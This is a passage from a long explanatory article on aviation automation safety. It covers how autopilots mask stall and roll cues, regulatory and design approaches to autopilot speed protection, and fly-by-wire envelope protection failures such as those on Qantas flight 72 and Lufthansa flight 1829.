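Comair flight 3272 is an example of masked roll. On 9 January 1997, the EMB-120 was approaching Detroit with 29 people on board, and controllers had asked the crew to slow in stages to 150 knots. The autopilot levelled the aircraft at 4,000 feet, switched to altitude hold and began a left turn. A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings.

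According to the FAA, the control wheel moved to the right as the bank passed 23°. The autopilot was countering the roll, but the bank kept increasing. Engine power was rising from idle, with more on the right side than the left, which would have pushed the aircraft further into the turn. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing force needed to hold the wing up. With the autopilot flying, the signs were a wheel turned away from the turn and a steepening bank. The turn also left less lift in reserve, since holding altitude in a 45° bank takes 41% more lift than flying with the wings level.

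The stick shaker activated at 146 knots with the bank beyond 45°, and the autopilot disconnected, which immediately ended its correction to the right. The aircraft rolled rapidly to 140°, nearly upside down, and the nose dropped to 50° below the horizon. Everyone on board died. The stall warning came with little notice because the system did not account for ice.

The NTSB blamed the FAA's icing standards and its failure to require adequate minimum speeds and de-icing procedures. It listed the crew's decision to fly near the bottom of the speed range as a contributing factor. Nine months before the accident, the manufacturer had revised its manual to tell crews to switch on the de-icing boots at the first sign of ice. The boots are rubber strips that inflate to crack the ice. Comair kept its old procedure of waiting for about half an inch to build up, because it believed that inflating the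 boots too early would leave a shell of ice they couldn't reach. Later tests on this aircraft type did not support that belief.

Pilots can detect forces that the autopilot is hiding by switching it off from time to time and feeling the controls. The handbook for some Caravans requires them to do this every ten minutes in icing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a Wright Air Service flight from Fairbanks in August 2021 describes a pilot who did not do this. The autopilot disengaged during a gentle descent at under 100 knots, and the aircraft rolled abruptly to the right and spiralled down. The ailerons felt jammed to the pilot. She regained control and landed with nobody hurt, although the aircraft was 805 lb over its weight limit for icing and both wings were damaged.

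As the speed falls, the automatic trim on many airliners holds the nose up by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface that carries the elevator. When the autopilot disconnects, there may be no jolt because the aircraft is balanced, but at too low a speed. The pilot then has to overcome the trim to lower the nose.

On 23 September 2007, this nearly caused the loss of a Thomsonfly Boeing 737-300 at Bournemouth. The autopilot was holding the glide path to the runway rather than an altitude, but the control loop works the same way. *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-3Q8, registration G-THOF* (AAIB, 2009) found that the autothrottle disengaged early in the approach with the engines at idle. A light flashed with no sound, and neither pilot noticed. The same light routinely flashed amber during approaches, and the AAIB thought crews had probably learned to filter it out.

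At first the loss of speed looked normal, because the crew wanted to slow to 135 knots. As the speed fell below that target, the autopilot kept following the glide path accurately by raising the nose and trimming. The captain noticed that the speed was 125 knots, took control and pushed the thrust levers fully forward to abandon the approach. The stick shaker activated at about 110 knots.

Engines mounted under the wings push the nose up when thrust increases. The captain pushed the control column forward, which countered this for a few seconds. Then the autopilot disengaged and the nose rose to 22° with the column fully forward. After a brief pause, it continued rising to 44° before the aircraft stalled and the nose fell. The lowest recorded speed was 82 knots. The crew reduced thrust, regained control and landed on their second approach.

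In Boeing's simulations of the incident, balancing the aircraft took nearly all the available elevator movement. Setting the stabiliser for the intended approach speed would have given the crew another 6.1° of elevator, while limiting the engines to their rated go-around thrust would have freed only 1.7°. According to the AAIB, trimming forward or reducing thrust could have prevented the upset, but the airline's drill for an approaching stall called for maximum thrust and did not mention trim.

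A month later, the autothrottle on the same aircraft disconnected again and the speed fell to 128 knots. That crew used about 75% engine speed and two short applications of forward trim, and the nose never rose above 8°. The result was better partly because of their technique and partly because they intervened at a higher speed than the Bournemouth crew.

### Disconnect or recover?

The simplest way for an autopilot to respond to a speed limit is to disconnect. It then stops raising the nose and adding trim. If a faulty sensor triggers the disconnection, the crew lose the autopilot but the aircraft does not dive. The pilot may also have options or information that the autopilot lacks. On the Caravan, only the pilot could add power, and on any aircraft the pilot may know about a mountain or traffic below.

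It can be worse if the autopilot stays engaged. Aerossurance's *ATP Serious Incident* (2015), an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Norwegian investigators on a cargo turboprop that lost speed in ice and mountain waves after reaching its cruising altitude in 2014. The autopilot was still engaged when violent buffeting began, 22 knots below the recommended minimum speed for icing. The first officer had to force the nose down and managed to disconnect the autopilot. The crew regained control after about 30 seconds.

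When the autopilot disconnects at the speed limit, the pilot has only seconds to understand the situation and respond correctly, but the speed has usually reached the limit because the pilot was not watching it. The NTSB cites research showing that surprise impairs pilots' performance and that pilots often struggle to recognise the onset of a stall.

An automatic recovery would not depend on that recognition. The autopilot would lower the nose and give up the altitude target, as some autopilots already do. The height needed to regain speed can be small. Ignoring the continuing difference between drag and thrust, the exchange is

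Δh = (V₂² − V₁²)/2g

Going from 99 back to 118 knots takes about 180 feet of altitude. Flight 445 had 4,000 feet below it, so it could safely have lost several times that much.

Comair had recommended a version of this in a memo to its pilots 13 months before its accident. The memo told them to use the autopilot in icing only in the mode that holds airspeed, because that mode would start a descent if the aircraft could not maintain its speed. It also set a minimum of 160 knots in icing. Comair's bulletin of October 1996 did not repeat that blanket minimum, and flight 3272 was in altitude hold at about 150 knots when it began its last turn.

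Automatic recovery has its own dangers. It takes the aircraft below the assigned altitude without the crew's approval, which could be fatal near high ground, and a false speed reading could trigger it in normal flight. Its threshold also has to allow for ice, weight and bank, or it may act too late.

The system could also warn the pilot well before the autopilot disconnects. In 2001, Brazil's aviation authority banned use of the EMB-120's autopilot in icing, then lifted the ban for aircraft with a low-speed alarm. An earlier warning helps only if the pilot acts on it. On the Wright Air flight, the low-speed alert activated at 107 knots about 16, 5 and 2½ minutes before the upset. In 2024, Voepass flight 2283, an ATR 72 turboprop, crashed in Brazil after a series of low-speed alerts.

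After the Bering Air accident, the NTSB focused on the pilot's part in the handover from automation and asked the FAA to require training in preventing and recovering from upsets at most charter and commuter operators. The FAA had turned down similar requests, partly because it did not consider the lack of such training a significant factor in these operators' accidents. The NTSB counted 11 accidents between 2008 and 2025 in which a stall or spin was a defining event, nine of them fatal. Most happened during take-off, initial climb, approach or landing, and in many the aircraft stalled too low for the pilot to have much chance of recovering.

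These accidents do not show how often disconnection works, because a pilot who hears the horn, lowers the nose and adds power may never appear in an accident report. Recorded data from routine flights could supply the missing cases. The NTSB has asked since 2016 for all charter and commuter operators to collect and review such data, but the FAA had not begun rulemaking to require this when the NTSB published its Bering Air report in July 2026.

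## Speed protection inside the autopilot

When the Bering Air Caravan slowed to 99 knots, its autopilot disconnected and left the recovery to the pilot. An autopilot with speed protection can instead stop following its target and lower the nose, or call for more thrust, while the aircraft still has some margin. Since 2006, US rules have required new large aircraft designs to have some protection against unsafe speeds, but manufacturers choose the method, and the methods vary widely.

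### The rule and its history

Paragraph (h) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section (14 CFR 25.1329) requires a means of keeping the speed within "an acceptable margin" of the normal flight envelope while the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle is in use. If the speed goes outside the permitted range anyway, there must be a means of preventing the automation from guiding the aircraft to an unsafe speed. The paragraph gives no numerical values for the margin or for an unsafe speed. Paragraph (i) requires the cockpit to show the current mode and any automatic reversion to another, and the position of a selector switch is not an acceptable indication.

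The European Aviation Safety Agency's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 18/2006* (2006) traces the rule to the April 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. The crew and the autopilot had worked against each other until the aircraft was out of trim, and it stalled. The accident prompted an FAA study, published in 1996, which found that crews often misunderstood what their automation could do and were not aware enough of low speed and energy.

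In August 1997, the FAA asked a joint group of regulators and manufacturers to rewrite the US and European rules together. FAA's *Task 1* (1997) allowed the group 18 months. The group delivered its recommendation in April 2002, the FAA published a proposal in August 2004, and the final rule took effect in May 2006.

The FAA's proposal was stricter than the final rule because it said that the flight guidance system itself "must not provide guidance or control to an unsafe speed". According to the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the manufacturer Dassault objected that this would rule out designs that only alert the crew, even though the FAA had said it would accept them. The FAA agreed and changed the text to require "a means" of prevention, which can be the pilot responding to an alert. EASA's proposal later that year kept the stricter sentence, although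 the FAA considered the two versions identical in effect.

An autopilot can therefore comply with the US rule and still hold its climb rate until the aircraft stalls, if the crew ignore a timely alert. This is in tension with the FAA's view that crews cannot be relied on to watch the airspeed. The best defence of the rule is that responding to an alert is easier than noticing a slow change on a display.

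In Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, the FAA also lets a manufacturer rely on other systems, such as the flight controls, for equivalent protection. Where the autopilot provides the speed protection, the FAA wants pitch and thrust to work together, and suggests that the autothrottle should engage automatically if it is off. The FAA specifically asks manufacturers to consider what happens in vertical speed mode when the pilot selects a rate that the aircraft cannot achieve.

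The rule does not apply to most aircraft. It covers only new designs and significant changes to old ones, and a manufacturer can avoid parts of it by showing that compliance would be impractical. In 2013, a working group reported on the existing fleet under an assignment set out in the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2011). It surveyed about 24,000 airliners, roughly 85% of the world's fleet, all of types certified before the update. About 36% had no low-speed alert before the stick shaker. The rule is in Part 25, the standards for transport-category aeroplanes, so it also does not apply to helicopters or to small aeroplanes such as the Caravan.

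### Giving up a climb rate sooner than an altitude

The Cirrus SR20, a light piston aircraft, also falls outside the rule, but it was available with an autopilot that has underspeed protection. A supplement to the aircraft's manual divides the autopilot's vertical modes into two groups by how much a loss of height matters (Cirrus Design, 2014).

| | Vertical speed and other modes that can spare height | Altitude hold, glide path, take-off and go-around modes |
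|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Airspeed falls to a set minimum | Stall warning activates |
| Pitch | Holds the minimum airspeed | Gains 1 knot per second until the warning stops, then 2 knots more |
| Roll | Stays on the selected heading or route | Levels the wings |
| When the pilot adds power | Holds the minimum speed until the aircraft can meet its original target | Holds the speed if the increase is small, or pitches up to regain the altitude or glide path if it is large |

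As the speed approaches the minimum, a yellow MINSPD label appears above the airspeed display and a voice says "AIRSPEED" once. Cirrus Design (2014) lists a further warning, UNDERSPEED PROTECT ACTIVE, for the more powerful SR22. The pilot can end the protection by adding power, disconnecting the autopilot, or selecting a flight path the aircraft can sustain, such as a descent.

The recovery from a stall warning is gentle. Gaining 1 knot per second requires a flight path about 3° lower than the one that holds speed constant, which adds about 370 ft/min to the rate of descent at 70 knots.

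In altitude hold and the other height-critical modes, the autopilot keeps the original target. Garmin, which makes the system, says in its G2000 cockpit guide that these modes change from active to armed, ready to take over again. If the pilot adds a lot of power, the autopilot detects the acceleration and pitches up "aggressively", in Cirrus's word, to return to the altitude or glide path.

The two triggers also fail differently. Cirrus Design notes that in vertical speed mode, only airspeed triggers the protection, and the autopilot may act before or after the stall warning. A stuck vane like the one on the Citation over Coventry would not disable that protection. In altitude hold, protection depends on the stall warning system, and Cirrus Design warns that it stops working if that system fails, so a stuck vane could disable it.

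### Replacing the selected mode

The Fokker 100, a Dutch airliner from the 1980s, deals with an excessive climb rate by changing modes. Its manual appears in a collection of manufacturers' descriptions in the FAA's *Low Airspeed Alerting Task* (2022). If the pilot selects a climb rate that the engines cannot support, the following happens:

1. The autothrottle increases thrust to the limit for that phase of flight.
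2. If this is not enough, the autopilot holds the climb rate and lets the speed fall.
3. About 15 knots below the selected speed, an alert tells the crew that the automation is missing its target.
4. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, the autopilot changes from vertical speed to level change, Fokker's name for flight level change mode. Pitch now controls speed. The aircraft accelerates to the selected speed, or to the minimum allowable speed if that is higher, and then climbs to the selected altitude at whatever rate the thrust allows.

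Unlike the Cirrus system, this one does not resume the old climb rate when the speed recovers. That makes sense, because the same target could cause the same problem again a few thousand feet higher.

A reversion like this would probably have prevented the Citation's stall. By the AAIB's figures, 1.3 times the stalling speed was about 141 knots, and the aircraft slowed below that speed nearly two minutes before it stalled.

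The Fokker's reversion speed gives less protection at high altitude. The aircraft's minimum allowable speed rises from 1.3 times the stalling speed at low level to 1.62 times at 35,000 feet, to leave a margin above buffet. The manual describes no similar increase in the reversion speed. If the figures are meant literally, the aircraft could slow to 20% below its minimum allowable speed before the autopilot stopped holding the climb rate.

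The same logic protects against overspeed. If a descent is too steep, the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle, and the crew get an alert when the aircraft is about 15 knots above the selected speed. At the maximum speed, the autopilot replaces vertical speed mode with level change, slows the aircraft, and continues down to the selected altitude at a gentler rate.

Reversion to level change does not cover a case like the Thomsonfly approach to Bournemouth, where the autothrottle had disengaged with the engines at idle. The Fokker has a backup for this called alpha mode. When the speed falls to about 5 knots below 1.3 times the stalling speed, the autothrottle engages automatically and can use full go-around thrust, unless the crew have switched it off at the panel. If that thrust is not enough to accelerate the aircraft, the autopilot also lowers the nose.

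The manual warns that engines take time to respond from idle, so the speed may fall well below the minimum before it recovers. A pilot who pushes the thrust levers forward in the meantime to help meets heavy resistance and may think they are jammed. The mechanism resists the push as interference, even though the push and the automation's command are both meant to restore speed.

### Adding thrust first

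Lowering the nose gains speed but takes the aircraft off its flight path. Adding thrust can restore the speed while keeping the aircraft on the path, so some designs use thrust first.

The Dassault Falcon 7X, a business jet, protects against low speed in two stages. According to the description in the FAA collection, when the speed falls about 5 knots below the minimum for normal operation, the autothrottle engages itself if necessary and can increase thrust to the full take-off setting. If the speed keeps falling, the autopilot lowers the flight path. The crew hear "Increase speed" and see a flashing yellow PROT label. If the speed still falls into a lower band, the autopilot disconnects and the flight controls take over stall prevention.

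Both stages can begin early if the aircraft is slowing quickly, because it then uses up its speed margin sooner. A 5-knot margin lasts 25 seconds at the Citation's deceleration of 12 knots a minute, but only 2.5 seconds at the 2 knots per second of the Boeing 757 at Goa.

Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls also have two thrust functions that protect against low speed. When the autothrust is holding a speed, it keeps the speed from falling below VLS, the lowest selectable speed, even if the pilot has selected a lower one. The other function, alpha floor, makes the autothrust command full go-around thrust and display A.FLOOR when the angle of attack passes a certain value, whatever thrust the pilot has set.

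Alpha floor activated too late to save an A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Airbus then lowered the triggering angle and made the function respond earlier when the speed is falling fast. The FAA limits how low the angle can be, because it treats alpha floor as equivalent to a stall warning and requires that pilots can make normal turns without triggering it. At the same speed, a level turn at 30° of bank needs 15% more lift than straight flight, and therefore a higher angle of attack, so a trigger low enough to activate alpha floor on every slow approach would also activate it in some normal turns.

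Alpha floor does not change the target that the autopilot is following. The thrust it adds is the right remedy if the aircraft is slow because the engines are at idle, but it would have done little for the Aeromexico DC-10, whose engines were already at the autothrottle's limit. In that situation, the protection has to act on pitch. On these Airbus aircraft, the flight controls do this as a last resort by limiting the angle of attack.

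### When the path matters more than the speed

At 35,000 feet, an autopilot can abandon its climb rate to preserve speed with almost no consequence for the crew. On the approach to a runway, the same response could fly the aircraft into the ground. The 737 at Bournemouth slowed from an intended 135 knots to about 110 before the stick shaker activated. Regaining those 25 knots by descending, without extra thrust, would have taken about 270 feet on top of the normal descent, which is worthwhile at 1,500 feet but impossible at 200.

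The FAA says that speed protection should not interfere with approach and landing. If thrust cannot maintain both the glide path and the approach speed, the autopilot may stay on the path while the speed falls to the protection threshold. It may then leave the path to hold that speed, stay on the path and alert the crew, or alert the crew and disconnect. In every case, the FAA expects the pilot to add thrust and regain a normal approach or abandon the landing.

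Holding the path makes sense only until the wing nears a stall, because a stalled wing cannot hold it. This is the argument for Cirrus's choice to wait for the stall warning in its height-critical modes. The aircraft keeps its path for as long as the wing can safely support it, then gives up only as much height as it needs to. The disadvantage is that the autopilot has used nearly all the margin by then, so a late or silent stall warning leaves no margin. Cirrus applies the same logic to a go-around. If the engine cannot support the climb the autopilot is attempting, the protection waits for the stall warning even though the aircraft may be close to the ground.

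The Cirrus system uses the selected mode as a substitute for information about what is below the aircraft. It treats altitude hold as critical even over open sea at 10,000 feet, where losing 200 feet would be harmless, and vertical speed mode as less critical even when the pilot is using it to climb over a hill. This rule is simple and predictable, but it will sometimes protect altitude when speed matters more, or the reverse.

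An autopilot may also need to hold altitude because of other aircraft. Airliners at cruising height may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so climbing to lose excess speed could create a conflict. The FAA prefers altitude hold to stay active when the aircraft slightly exceeds its maximum operating speed, and suggests a margin of about 6 knots. Within that margin, the autothrottle should reduce thrust, and if it doesn't, the standard overspeed alert should prompt the crew to do so. Beyond the margin, the autopilot may leave the altitude. This delay is acceptable because the maximum operating speed is well below the speed at which the aircraft is in danger, whereas at low speed 6 knots can be a large part of the remaining safety margin.

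Near the ground, the best protection is to add thrust while the engines still have time to respond. In 2013, the crew of Asiana flight 214 did not monitor their airspeed closely enough on the approach to San Francisco, and the Boeing 777 crashed. Its low-speed alert got the crew's attention too late to prevent the crash. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) recommended that the FAA require new designs to give a timely low-energy alert, with or without automatic protection, when the aircraft is set up for landing. Unlike 25.1329(h), the proposed rule would also apply when the pilot is flying by hand without automation.

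### What ice does to the threshold

Many of these systems act on a speed that is supposed to correspond to a safe angle of attack, which works only if the computer has the right weight. The Fokker, for example, calculates its minimum speed from the weight, so an aircraft heavier than the weight in its computer has less margin than intended. Measuring the angle directly avoids this problem, but not every autopilot receives the measurement. In 2002, associations of US and Canadian manufacturers asked the FAA to make clear that 25.1329(h) did not require new systems such as angle-of-attack sensing. They wrote in their letter, which is in the FAA's file on the rule, that an autopilot without a suitable sensor should provide the best compromise possible.

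A false airspeed reading can trigger the protection in normal flight, but it is worse than a wrong weight because a reading that is too high can keep the protection from ever activating.

Ice affects speed protection even when the system has the right weight and speed, because it lowers the wing's maximum lift coefficient, which raises the stalling speed. For an aircraft with landing flaps, the FAA has accepted protection that begins at about 1.13 times the reference stalling speed. Stalling speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the maximum lift coefficient, so losing 22% of that coefficient raises the stalling speed by 13%, and the wing would stall just as the protection was about to begin.

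Ice can make a wing stall at a lower angle of attack, so protection based on measuring that angle can still act too late. The stall warning on Comair flight 3272 came late for this kind of reason, and any autopilot protection triggered by it would have been late too. The FAA says that if a manufacturer adjusts the stall warning for ice, it should adjust the autopilot's protection to match.

The Falcon and the Cirrus change their thresholds when the anti-ice system is on. In the Cirrus Design supplement, the minimum speed with the flaps up rises from 80 to 85 knots. By the same formula, this increase keeps the original percentage margin above stall speed if ice has reduced the maximum lift coefficient by about 11%, but a larger reduction would leave a smaller margin.

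The adjustment also depends on the pilot, because it follows the setting of the anti-ice system rather than the state of the wing. If the threshold were linked to de-icing boots, a crew following Comair's old procedure of waiting for ice to build up would have only clean-wing protection until they turned the boots on. The FAA notes that a crew using the autopilot may not realise that ice is building up or how much it is affecting the aircraft's handling, so they may not know that they need to turn the adjustment on.

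### The effect on accidents

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many accidents or upsets autopilot speed protection has prevented. When the FAA issued the rule changing 25.1329, it calculated that the whole package of changes would be worth its cost if it averted seven accidents over 34 years. According to the Federal Register, the agency was not certain that the changes would have prevented earlier accidents.

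The group that drafted the rule listed accidents and incidents that the rule might have prevented or made less serious. The list begins with a China Airlines 747 in 1985 and includes an accident on 9 January 1997, the date of the Comair crash. The assessment covered the whole rule, not just speed protection, and the group called it "very subjective".

*SE192*, a plan for adding low-speed alerts to existing airliners, cites a US Commercial Aviation Safety Team study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents. In eight of them, the crew's lack of awareness contributed to low energy and a stall. Better protection might address events like these eight, but the count doesn't show how many it would prevent.

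The 2013 working group would not recommend requiring low-speed alerts on existing aircraft until someone had quantified how well they worked. According to its report, in the FAA file, none of the aircraft in the low-speed incidents it considered had an alert that met the updated standards. This is weak evidence in favour of such alerts, because every aircraft type in the group's survey predated those standards, so there were few compliant aircraft that could have had an incident.

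The Cirrus fleet might allow a better test, because underspeed protection was optional and owners fly the same type of aircraft with and without it. Researchers would have to account for differences between the pilots, since those who paid for the protection may also be more careful. They would also need recorded data from routine flights to count the times the protection worked and nobody filed a report.

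## Envelope protection in the flight controls, and what happens when its sensors are wrong

Speed protection in the autopilot and autothrottle does little to stop a pilot who is flying by hand from stalling. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, designers can put envelope protection in the flight control computers, which receive electrical signals from the pilot's controls and calculate how far to move each control surface. The autopilot's commands go through the same computers, so the protection works whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying. The Airbus A320 of the late 1980s was the first airliner with a full set of such limits.

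A pilot can switch off the autopilot with one button, but no single button on an Airbus switches off the flight control computers, so a protection that acts on a false reading can be much harder to stop.

### How the angle-of-attack limit works

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 describe a system much like those on earlier Airbus models. In ordinary flight, pulling the stick back commands a load factor. When the pilot lets go, the computers return the aircraft to 1 g, trim it, and keep it on its new flight path until the next command.

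This has the same weakness as altitude hold. If the pilot levels off with too little thrust and lets go of the stick, the aircraft holds its path and loses speed. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot would have to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up, but this aircraft stays in trim, so the pilot feels no such force. The FAA wrote that experience with such aircraft had shown that pilots got too few cues as the speed fell below normal, and it required a low-energy warning.

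As the angle of attack rises, the protection acts at these thresholds:

1. At an angle called alpha prot, the stick begins to command an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot leaves the stick alone, the computers hold alpha prot, lowering the nose as necessary. They also stop trimming nose-up.
2. At a somewhat higher angle, alpha floor adds thrust.
3. At alpha max, which the FAA calls alpha limit, the aircraft settles with the stick fully back. This angle is below the stall, and the pilot cannot command a higher one.

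In the level-off example, the aircraft would slow to alpha prot and then start to descend, leaving its flight path to avoid a stall. The thresholds vary with flap setting, and also with Mach number because a wing stalls at a lower angle of attack close to the speed of sound.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) for the Bombardier BD-500, now sold as the Airbus A220, set out how to test such a limit. In straight flight and in 30° banked turns, test pilots slow the aircraft by no more than 1 knot per second until the stick reaches its rear stop, then hold the stick there. The aircraft must settle without rolling uncommanded or dropping its nose as it would in a stall. The manufacturer must also test faster entries and show that the protection works in ice, gusts and wind shear.

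An aircraft that meets these conditions needs no separate stall warning in normal operation. The manufacturer must still provide one for any failure of the protection that it cannot show to be "extremely improbable", which in certification usually means about once in a billion flight hours.

### Pitch, bank, load and speed

Airbus flight controls limit several other quantities. The figures in the table are for the A380, except the high-speed limit, which comes from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350.

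| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down |
| Bank | 67°, or 45° above the maximum operating speed |
| Load factor, flaps up | The FAA requires the pilot to have at least 2.5 g and −1 g available |
| Load factor, flaps extended | At least 2 g and 0 g available |
| Speed | Automatic nose-up command from 10 knots above the maximum operating speed |

The 67° bank limit roughly matches the 2.5 g load limit, because holding height in a turn requires a load factor of 1/cos(bank), which is 2.56 at 67°. An aircraft limited to 2.5 g could not hold its height in a steeper turn. Past 33° of bank, the A380 also tends to reduce its bank when the pilot releases the stick.

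On the A350, the speed limit works like the angle-of-attack limit. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the speed settles at 10 knots below the design dive speed, the highest speed in the structural calculations. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft slows to below its maximum operating speed. The protection commands the nose up earlier when the aircraft is accelerating quickly.

### Special conditions

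The FAA writes special conditions when an aircraft has a feature that its general rules did not anticipate. According to the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017), regulators had approved envelope protection this way since the late 1980s, one design at a time. The practice has continued with the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Gulfstream G700 and G800, which cover an angle-of-attack limit, and its *Special Conditions* for the Airbus A321neo XLR, which cover a similar limit and alpha floor.

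The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) for another Gulfstream, the G400, show how an aircraft's structural strength can come to depend on a protection. The ordinary rule requires a margin between the design cruising speed and the design dive speed. Engineers calculate it by supposing that an upset tips the aircraft 7.5° below its path at cruising speed, and that the pilot waits 20 seconds before pulling out at 1.5 g. If thrust and drag are balanced at the start, gravity adds

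9.81 × sin 7.5° × 20 ≈ 26 m/s

or about 50 knots. The actual gain is smaller because drag rises with speed. The G400's protection limits how far the pilot can push the nose down above cruising speed, which prevents the aircraft from flying the full manoeuvre. Gulfstream therefore asked to use a smaller margin.

The FAA allowed this if failures that affect the margin occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. For a fleet that flies 300,000 hours a year, that means fewer than three such failures a year. The aircraft must also alert the pilots to a failure, and the flight manual must give a lower maximum operating speed to use afterwards.

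For the A380, the FAA had accepted up to one failure in 1,000 hours if the aircraft announced it, the pilots slowed down and the airline did not begin a flight with the system inoperative. Boeing objected that the FAA had held its 777 to the stricter rate. The FAA answered that Boeing had not presented comparable failure announcements for the 777. The G400 must meet the stricter rate and announce failures, but the FAA may let it begin a flight with the protection inoperative if it flies at the reduced speeds.

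A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and a pilots' union produced the 2017 report while trying to replace special conditions with a general rule. Its members agreed that protections should be reliable, but not on how to require it. Airbus thought the general rules on system failures were enough. Transport Canada wanted the regulation to specify one failure in 100,000 hours for the systems that limit angle of attack and load, because they substitute for an aircraft's basic aerodynamic characteristics. The majority chose the word "improbable" without a number.

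The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD Recommendation Report* (2020) noted that a protection might also stop test pilots from reaching the speeds the rules required. Manufacturers said that on one recent US programme, this problem had discouraged the designer from extending the protection to high Mach numbers, although doing so would have made the aircraft safer. The working group proposed letting test pilots disable or modify the protection.

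### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's angle-of-attack and load limits are hard, meaning the pilot cannot override them with the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for the fly-by-wire 777. As the aircraft nears a stall or banks past about 35°, the computers make the controls heavier, but a pilot who applies enough force can go further. The FAA accepts both approaches. Under its A380 conditions, the manufacturer does not have to set a load limit, but if it sets one beyond the structural limit, the controls should have a very obvious feel to deter the pilot.

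Hard limits let a pilot use all of the available performance immediately. With a mountain ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. The NTSB noted that this protection let the captain of US Airways flight 1549 pull fully back without risking a stall when he ditched his A320 in the Hudson River in January 2009, after losing thrust in both engines. It also found that features of the same system kept the aircraft from reaching the full angle of attack allowed in normal operation, which slightly reduced the available performance.

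Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times its limit load, or 3.75 g for a limit of 2.5 g, and a hard limit puts this reserve out of the pilot's reach. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power on one engine, rolled over and dived towards the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g, damaged the tail and landed safely. The radius of a pull-out, at the bottom of the dive, is

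R = V²/g(n − 1)

At 150 m/s, that is about 1,500 metres at 2.5 g and 570 metres at 5 g. The Citation over Coventry also exceeded its design load while recovering.

Airbus replies that the A320's protections would have kept the 747 from rolling into a dive. According to an FAA summary, Airbus research found that pilots rarely, if ever, use the extra load capacity to avoid a collision, and that other features of Airbus's controls would have prevented most or all of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the limit load.

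This evidence is useful, but it comes from the manufacturer, and the FAA gives no figures. The second finding also depends on the other protections working at the time. On the other side, the recoveries show that extra load can save an aircraft, but not how often pilots who are free to apply it break or stall one. Comparing Airbus and Boeing accident rates would not settle the question either, because the aircraft differ in much more than their limits.

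Soft limits have a clear advantage when a sensor is wrong, because the pilot can push through a false limit. On an Airbus, the pilot must first work out that the protection is the problem, then remove it by switching off some of the computers or sensor units it depends on, which puts the controls into a simpler mode called alternate law.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which process sensor readings for the aircraft's other computers, began sending short bursts of false data. The ATSB found that the unit was labelling the value of one quantity as another. One false angle of attack, 50.6°, matched the value a computer would get if it read the aircraft's altitude data as an angle.

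The flight control computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings to filter out bad ones, and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the current readings. If the stray reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected its source.

The filter could handle one short spike, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers processed it as a valid reading. Averaging a spike of 50.6° with a true reading of about 2° gives 26°, far above any angle the protection would allow.

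Two minutes after the fault began, the angle-of-attack protection and a related function that counters pitch-up together commanded 10° of nose-down elevator. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the load factor reached −0.8 g, which threw unrestrained people into the ceiling. The autopilot had already disconnected. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Then the false value passed and he regained control, 650 feet lower. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

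During the first pitch-down, the crew could only pull back and wait. Airbus later gave pilots a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way, and it redesigned the filter.

The ATSB knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That rate is hundreds of times lower than the failure rate the FAA accepts for the G400's protection, but the FAA's figure is for a protection that stops working. In normal cruise, that failure does nothing to the aircraft, and an alert gives the crew time to slow down. A protection that acts when it should not can injure people before the crew can react.

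### Lufthansa flight 1829

In the Qantas case, only one of the three readings was wrong. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at between 4° and 5° as it climbed from Bilbao on its way to Munich with 109 people on board. Because the two frozen vanes agreed with each other, the computers rejected the third, which was correct.

Voting among three sensors works well when they fail independently. If each vane independently had a one in 100,000 chance of freezing in a given hour, the chance of any two freezing in that hour would be about 3 in 10 billion. But all three vanes fly through the same cloud, and identical vanes have the same weaknesses, so the real risk can be much higher.

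A reading of 4° or 5° was normal for the climb and did not trigger the protection at first. As the aircraft climbed, its Mach number rose, which lowered alpha prot. Near 31,000 feet, alpha prot dropped below the frozen reading, and the computers lowered the nose as if the aircraft were too close to a stall.

Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack, and the correction ends. With the vanes frozen, the measurement stayed the same however far the nose went down. The dive also tended to increase the Mach number, which lowered alpha prot and increased the apparent error. Like the autopilots in the earlier accidents, the protection kept correcting regardless of the effect on the aircraft.

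The aircraft descended at up to about 4,000 ft/min. The co-pilot could not stop the descent with the stick, and the captain took over and levelled off at about 27,000 feet by holding the stick well back. After consulting the airline's engineers, the crew switched off air data units to put the aircraft in alternate law, which removed the protection. They landed safely at Munich.

In December 2014, EASA warned in an emergency directive that in the worst case even full back stick would not stop such a descent. It told pilots to switch off two of the three air data units if they could not stop the nose from continuing to drop. EASA later required airlines to replace the type of vane involved, and Airbus improved its software for detecting blocked vanes.

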